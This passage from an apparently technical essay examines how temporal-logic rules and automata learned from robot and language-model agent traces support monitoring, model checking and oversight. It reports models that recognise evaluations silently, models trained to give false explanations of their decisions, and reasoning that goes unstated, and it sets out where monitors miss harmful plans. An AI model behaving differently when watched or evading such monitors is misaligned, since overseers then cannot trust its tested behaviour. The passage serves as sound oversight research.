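The features seem to matter more. Rudin's 2018 paper limits the claim mainly to structured data with naturally meaningful features. In a credit file, someone has already turned a person's history into useful quantities, such as the number of recent inquiries. In a photograph, the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether there is a chair, so any useful description has to combine thousands of pixels. No short rule over pixels is close to an accurate model, so the closeness assumption fails. Adding wrong labels would lower the neural network's measured accuracy without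 improving the short rule.

Rudin also argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But a network whose reasoning is partly visible is still very different from a rule that a person can apply by hand.

### What this means for behaviour traces

Depending on the propositions, recorded behaviour can consist of features that are meaningful on their own, as in a credit file, or of raw data like the pixels in a photograph. If all 256 four-step robot traces are equally common and the correct labels follow G(p → F d), how accurate can a learner be when the recording leaves something out?

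| Propositions recorded | Highest accuracy any model can reach | Formula that reaches it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickups only | 67% | true | 1 |
| deliveries only | 83% | F G d | 3 |
| both | 100% | G(p → F d) | 5 |

The limits in the second column apply to every model, including the largest neural network. With only deliveries in the data, runs that look identical can have different labels, and a model can do no better than give the more common one. The formula F G d, "the run ends with a delivery", already does this. The missing pickups act like noise, and the short formula is as accurate as a black box. But matching a black box does not make the formula a good description, since both are wrong about one run in six.

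When the log includes both propositions, limiting formulas to three nodes lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points, while a limit of five nodes doesn't lower it at all. An engineer who tried only very short formulas would therefore see a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that disappears when the formula can have two more nodes.

Interpretability and accuracy do trade off when the recording contains the relevant facts only in raw form. For example, a log might contain camera images and joint angles but no entries for pickups or deliveries. A neural network may learn to recognise both events and classify the runs accurately, but a short formula with thresholds on single pixels or angles probably cannot.

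One remedy is to train networks to detect p and d and then learn a formula over their output. The formula stays short, but its accuracy now depends on the detectors. Suppose each detector is wrong at 1% of the steps, independently, and the robot makes its last delivery at step 20 of a 50-step run and then idles. This good run will look bad if there is a false pickup in the last 30 steps with no false delivery at that step or later, which happens in more than a fifth of such runs. The rule is readable and exactly right, but the verdicts are still unreliable, and they now depend on networks that nobody can read.

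Whether interpretability reduces accuracy also depends on the purpose of the description. Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off when someone approximates a model that has already been chosen. That model's outputs follow without noise from a complicated function, so few simple models approximate it well. Many uses of behaviour traces are of this kind, because they aim to describe what a trained controller does rather than predict a chance event. For example, short formulas made many mistakes when describing one strategy of the robot that had learned four ways of pushing objects. Predicting whether a mission will succeed is closer to the credit problem, because weather, opponents and luck also affect the result.

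For noisy tabular data, Rudin and colleagues recommend training black boxes first and then trying to match their accuracy with a readable model. The same comparison is useful for traces. If a black box does much better than the best short formula on held-out runs, the log contains information that the formula misses, and a larger size limit, a richer language or a better proposition may capture it. If both do badly, the log may lack an important fact, the outcome may depend on chance, or both learners may have missed a pattern like the odd-number rule. Equal accuracy therefore does not prove that the short formula captures every pattern in the log.

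## What a learned description adds to trust and oversight

Trust is a common motive for describing black boxes. Roy observes that people deploy intelligent systems after seeing them perform in a limited number of scenarios, and offers explanation and formal verification as ways to develop the trust that wider use requires. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. The description matches what the system does.
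2. A person or a program can check the description.
3. If the system does something unacceptable, the check reveals it.
4. People rely on the system more if it passes the check and less if it fails.

If all four hold, trust follows the facts. Each of them can fail, though, and for a different reason.

### Faithfulness

A description is faithful to a system if it matches the system's behaviour on new runs as well as on the recorded ones. Fitting the recorded runs is not enough. For example, X F d fitted the robot's first four traces but was wrong about v3.

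The direct way to estimate a formula's faithfulness is to collect fresh runs and count how many it gets wrong. If it gets 6 of 300 wrong, the estimated error is 2%, and with 95% confidence the real error is below about 4%. The certification test described earlier is the case where it gets none wrong.

An overseer needs separate error rates for good and bad runs, because overall accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. If the robot fails in 5% of its runs, 300 runs would contain only about 15 bad ones. Rarer behaviour is even harder to assess, since something that happens in one run in 10,000 has a 97% chance of not appearing in 300 runs.

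Fresh runs also have to come from the setting where people will use the system. Test runs may not represent that setting if the system can recognise a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being evaluated, a formula learned from test runs may match every further test run and still be wrong about ordinary use.

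### The robot's rule as a monitor

A person can read a learned rule to judge the system, or a machine can apply the rule to the system's runs. In the experiments on human readers, people often approved specifications that allowed the bad outcome. This is strong evidence against relying on human reading alone, but much weaker evidence against having a machine apply the rule.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a run against a rule as the run happens. One way to build a monitor is formula progression, which Roy and Huang use to find traces that distinguish two formulas. After each step, the monitor works out what the rest of the run must satisfy and whether the rule would hold if the run ended there.

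For G(p → F d), a pickup without a delivery adds the demand F d. An idle step leaves that demand in place, and a delivery removes it. On the negative trace v3 = {p}{d}{p}, the monitor goes through these stages:

| Step just read | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Verdict if the run ended here |
|---|---|---|
| none | G(p → F d) | satisfied |
| {p} | F d ∧ G(p → F d) | violated |
| {d} | G(p → F d) | satisfied |
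| {p} | F d ∧ G(p → F d) | violated |

Only two different demands occur, and they correspond to the states "clear" and "owing" of the robot's automaton, so the monitor needs one bit of memory however long the run is.

This monitor cannot announce a violation before the run ends, because a delivery may still come. That makes it a poor alarm for a robot that works all day. A rule with a deadline is more useful. Suppose that every pickup needs a delivery within two further steps:

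G(p → (d ∨ X d ∨ X X d)).

On the run {p}{}{}, the remaining requirement is d ∨ X d after the pickup and d after the first idle step. It becomes false after the second idle step, so the monitor can stop the robot at once. Roy's thesis includes a learner for Metric Temporal Logic, a logic that can express time limits, and examines the trade-off between a formula's size and how long a monitor may have to wait to evaluate it.

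Monitoring with a learned formula still works when people misread the formula, because the computer evaluates it exactly and nobody has to foresee every run it allows. When the monitor raises an alarm, a person only has to decide whether that one run is acceptable. If the alarm was false, the run becomes a new labelled example for the learner.

The rule itself can still be wrong. A monitor for X F d would check it without error and still accept v3. Such misses raise no alarm, so someone also has to inspect a random sample of the accepted runs.

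### Model checking

A monitor checks one run at a time, whereas a model checker examines every run that a model of the system allows. Suppose the robot's controller has three states: empty, carrying and stopped. A pickup takes it from empty to carrying, and a delivery takes it back. It can idle in either of those states, and it stops when the battery runs out.

The model checker combines these situations with the monitor's two states and searches for a path on which the robot stops while the monitor is "owing". It immediately finds one in which the robot picks up an object and its battery dies. If the engineer changes the controller so that the robot recharges before every pickup and never stops while carrying an object, no such path remains. The check covers all of the model's infinitely many runs.

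Checking a model gives a guarantee about that model, but a black box comes without a model to check. An engineer could learn an automaton from the black box's runs and check that instead, but the result would be only as reliable as the learned automaton.

Language models add a further difficulty because their outputs are partly random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic is the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models, and that model checking is the most common method. The survey also notes that standard temporal logics assume a system either satisfies a property or does not, whereas the safety of a random system is probabilistic. A model checker would find a violating path in almost any realistic model of such an agent, so an overseer needs to know how likely that path is.

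Verification also needs a specification, and Neider and Roy present learning as a way to obtain one. The learned formula can serve as a requirement only if the labels express what people want, as when someone labels runs "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If the labels instead separate one agent's runs from another's, the formula only describes an agent's typical behaviour, and an agent that passes a check against that description may still be dangerous.

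### Checks that miss the problem

A description can be perfectly faithful and still omit unacceptable behaviour. For example, if a robot drops objects but no proposition records this, rules about its pickups and deliveries will not show it.

A check can also pass for an empty reason. In Roy's office example, a robot sometimes gets stuck at door 1 or door 2 on its way to fetch coffee, although a longer route through doors 3 and 4 is always open. Roy proposes verifying the following formula to make sure that the robot uses the longer route:

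F((door 1 closed ∨ door 2 closed) → F(door 3 open ∧ F door 4 open)).

If "door 3 open" records the state of the door, the right-hand side is true in every run, because doors 3 and 4 are always open. A robot that waits at door 1 forever would pass. The rule needs propositions for going through a door, and G in place of the outer F. A simple safeguard is to try every check on runs that people already know are bad. Roy's two failed runs would have revealed the flaw in this rule.

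### Felt and warranted trust

Trust in a system is warranted to the extent that the evidence supports relying on it. An explanation can make people trust a system more without improving that evidence. Suppose explanations raise people's approval of both sound and faulty systems from 60% to 80%. People now trust the systems more but are no better at telling which ones are sound.

The capture-the-flag experiment suggests this danger is real, since participants were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Surveys of whether people trust a system after reading its rule can't detect the problem. A better experiment would include faulty systems and measure how often people reject them.

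A monitor avoids part of this difficulty because its alarms do not depend on how anyone feels about the rule. But people can also trust a monitor too much, particularly if they see only that it has raised no alarms for a month and not how many failures it would have caught.

### Why one run failed and another succeeded

After a failure, people usually want to know how the failed run differed from successful ones. A formula learned from examples of both describes that difference, and its content depends on which runs the engineer compares.

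If the engineer compares all three of the robot's failures with its successes, the difference is F(p ∧ G ¬d), the negation of the robot's rule, which means that some pickup has no delivery at that step or later. If v2 is the only failure compared, "there is no delivery" is enough to distinguish it from the successes. If the failures are v1 and v3, "the run ends with a pickup" is enough. Each statement is true of the failures compared and false of the successes, but the three suggest different repairs.

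The difference may also be a side effect of the real cause, like the fact about the stacks that happened to identify one of Camacho and McIlraith's agents. An engineer can use the formula to pick a suspected cause, then change it and repeat the run to see whether the failure disappears.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. It learns an automaton in which each state has an estimated risk of failure, either within a few more steps or at any later time. In one example, two runs of an agent repairing a phone connection start along the same path. One reaches a high-risk state at step 13 and returns to it after more repair attempts, while the other reaches a low-risk state. According to the original logs, they diverged because the failed run left the phone in 2G mode with picture messaging still broken, while the successful run switched to 4G/5G.

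The automaton showed where the runs diverged, but a person needed the logs to understand why. PrefixGuard groups steps by how well they predict failure, so different actions may share one symbol. This may improve the warnings, but it makes the automaton harder to read on its own.

### Automata from neural networks

An early application was to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a list of numbers as their memory. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used Angluin's active learning method to extract automata from such networks. The trained network served as the teacher and could label any sequence, so negative examples were easy to obtain.

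Angluin's method also needs a way to check whether a proposed automaton is correct. Weiss and her co-authors grouped the network's internal states into finitely many regions and compared the resulting machine with the proposed automaton. When the two classified a sequence differently, the network's output showed whether the automaton was wrong or the grouping was too coarse. The search found short sequences that some networks misclassified despite perfect results on their test data. These sequences are more useful for oversight than the finished automaton, because anyone can confirm the mistakes by running the network.

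Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not carry a single state from step to step in this way. Rik Adriaensen and Jaron Maene nevertheless adapted Angluin's method to small transformers in 2024. They trained the networks on languages that finite automata can recognise, so a compact description was known to exist. A large language model may have no compact description.

Short descriptions can be much less faithful for policies that robots learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). For example, the formula for the pushing robot's strategy had an error rate of almost one in five.

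### Rules from the runs of language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search function or a program that edits files. Their logs are long but often contain few different actions, which suits automata. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned automata from 12 public datasets that cover software repair, web browsing, customer service and other tasks. They first labelled each message with an activity, using 6 to 42 different activities per dataset.

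The method needs no negative examples. It builds a tree of all recorded runs, as RPNI does, merges all states that the same activity leads to, and then drops most transitions that occur only once in the data. The resulting state machines have 7 to 43 states, one per activity plus a start state, and take less than a second to build.

Such a machine records only which activity may directly follow which, so it cannot express the robot's rule. The runs {p}{} and {p}{d}{} both end with an idle step and so lead to the same state, but a delivery is still due only after the first. Many safety rules also need memory of earlier steps, for example "ask for confirmation at some point before deleting a file".

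The tests for false acceptance show the same weakness. The machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. An overseer may be looking for a skipped step, but when Cho and colleagues deleted a single step from a real run, the rejection rate ranged from 61% to 98%, depending on the dataset.

The last stage of the method also affects faithfulness, because it drops most transitions that appear only once in the data. Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 runs are enough to recover a machine with 51 transitions with 95% confidence, if each transition appears in at least 1% of runs. That calculation counts only transitions that never appear as lost. Counting those that appear once as well raises the possible failure rate from 5% to 39%, and about 920 runs are needed to bring it back to 5%. Neither calculation covers behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, and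 a one-off digression that the method deletes could be dangerous.

Could the machines predict which runs fail? Checking whether a run fits the machine was no better than guessing, because Cho and colleagues built each machine from successful and failed runs together, and it accepts nearly every step of new runs of both kinds. Cho and colleagues therefore recorded how each run moved through the machine, including how often it visited each state and how surprising its steps were. They gave these measurements to a boosted-tree classifier. The results below are AUROC, the measure called AUC earlier, for which guessing scores 0.5:

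| Dataset | States | AUROC on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, telecoms | 43 | 0.941 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 25 | 0.903 |
| Safe and unsafe runs (ATBench) | 15 | 0.894 |
| Software repair (SWE-agent) | 25 | 0.799 |

These predictions are good, but they come from the classifier, not the readable machine. Studying the machine's 25 states would not show a person how the classifier combines the measurements. In a closely matched comparison on SWE-agent, the classifier scored 0.813 with measurements that used the machine and 0.793 with measurements that did not, so the machine itself added little there.

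Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that a person can read. It flags a run based on how often the run cycles and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, it flagged runs 32% of the way through on average. Of the flagged runs, 85.9% failed, and the monitor flagged 95.5% of all failures.

Those figures are unimpressive given that 84.3% of all the runs failed. They imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run. Still, Cho and colleagues report that a quarter of the way through, the measurements ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 0.66. That could help decide which runs a person should look at first, but it is too weak to justify stopping runs automatically.

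One machine, built from the customer-service runs of four language models, fitted each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of actions more than the language model does. If so, this kind of description mainly describes the working environment. It could remain valid when a company replaces the model, but if the new model is less safe, the description may not show it.

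The language model GPT-4.1 mini made better predictions when shown only the relevant part of a machine than when shown all of it. Asked to predict the next action in 1,095 customer-service cases, it was right 27.6% of the time with only the run so far, 52.2% with the full machine, and 65.1% with only the likely continuations from the current state. People may also find a small relevant part more useful than the whole diagram, though this study didn't test that.

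Rules about the order of actions can catch problems that aren't visible in the final answer. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks tool-using agents against temporal rules, gives an example of two runs in which an agent gives the same answer to a question about a piece of code but takes different steps to reach it. Both runs pass a test of the answer, but checking them against a rule about the required procedure can distinguish them.

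### Recovering a known rule when the explanation is false

A learned description of a real system is hard to judge because nobody knows the system's true rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training 720 small language models on known rules. Each model learned its own random decision tree for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Every path through the tree tests one to four of those facts.

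The models fell into three groups of 240. One group learned to explain its decisions truthfully, another learned to give confident but false explanations that named only irrelevant facts, and the third learned no explanations. All the models came from Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and made the right decision in more than 95% of test cases.

The investigator was also a language model. It saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote down a rule in English, and a second language model applied the rule to 90 further cases. This is learning a readable description from labelled examples, with a language model in place of a solver. In some trials the investigator also received the model's own explanations or the output of a tool that examines the network's internals. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

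| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program that votes over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

True explanations helped most, and false ones did slightly more harm than good. Relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each input fact influences the decision, added about four to six points whether the model's explanation was true or false. Several other tools that examine the model's internals, including circuit tracing, did not reliably help.

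The last row is particularly relevant to learned descriptions. The program collected decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes on each new case. It used neither explanations nor internals, yet when the explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It had an advantage, however, because it was designed to look for decision trees and the hidden rule was one. An overseer of a real system seldom knows which kind of rule to look for.

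Ten examples were too few for the complicated rules. Without explanations or tools, the investigator predicted 94.4% of decisions correctly when the decision tree tested one fact, but only 57.2% when it tested four. A complete tree of depth four has 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. Relevance patching raised accuracy on the four-fact trees to 60.8%. The method was better at identifying which facts mattered than how the model combined them.

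Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues chose the ten examples at random but suggest letting the investigator choose them, as the distinguishing queries used for temporal formulas do. The planted rules are also much simpler than most real behaviour, and the models are small, so success here would not guarantee success with a large model. The failures are still a reason for caution about tools that have never been tested against a known answer.

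### Behaviour and internal workings

A description of behaviour cannot distinguish two systems that have acted alike so far. One robot may deliver every object because it keeps track of what it carries, and another because it visits the delivery point every ten minutes. Their logs could look the same until someone moves the delivery point. Examining the robots' internals might reveal the difference before then.

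*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a more urgent reason to look inside AI models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is concerned that monitoring models through their outputs and written reasoning will become less effective, because the models do more of their thinking without writing it down. One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning.

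This concern applies only partly to rules over recorded actions. If an agent must not send a file before the user confirms, a monitor that reads the tool calls can detect the violation whatever the agent writes about its reasons. But the monitor can't detect it until the agent makes the forbidden call, and it will miss a harmful plan made up entirely of permitted actions.

Descriptions of a system's internals can also be unfaithful, and a complete one may not be possible. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey reports that it now focuses on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

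One of the newer tools, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also produces readable descriptions. It uses one language model trained to turn a network's internal activity into text and another trained to reconstruct the activity from that text. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activity, but the training does not directly reward text that is true or easy to understand. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

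Internal and behavioural descriptions work best as checks on each other. If an internal description suggests that an agent is ignoring a safety rule, its recorded actions can show whether it broke the rule. If a behavioural rule holds in every test but internal evidence indicates that the agent recognised the tests, there is reason to doubt that the rule will hold elsewhere.

### Readable to some people only

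Oversight also depends on who may read the description. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) argues that a company can have good reasons to use a readable model without fully revealing it to the people it affects. A lender's model, for example, is valuable partly because competitors do not have it. Anyone who receives an exact explanation for each refusal could gradually reconstruct the model, so a lender worried about this may prefer a black box with unreliable explanations.

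They propose explanations that are faithful but reveal little. Under their definition, a faithful explanation must contain every condition of a rule that the applicant meets, and it may also contain other conditions that are true of the applicant. Their program chooses these extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible. For example, suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. A 19-year-old applicant could receive the explanation "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under", which is faithful because it contains the income condition, and everyone who fits it is refused.

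They defend the extra condition by noting that the lender could split its rule into one for applicants aged 20 or under and one for older applicants, without changing any decisions. The explanation would then contain a complete rule. This is logically correct, but an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" wants to know what would have changed the decision, and the explanation wrongly suggests that being older might have helped. They would tell applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that does not correct the wrong impression.

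The proposal is easier to accept if an independent auditor can see the whole model. The auditor could verify that income alone decides the outcome and assess whether that is lawful, but applicants would then have to rely on the auditor's judgement.
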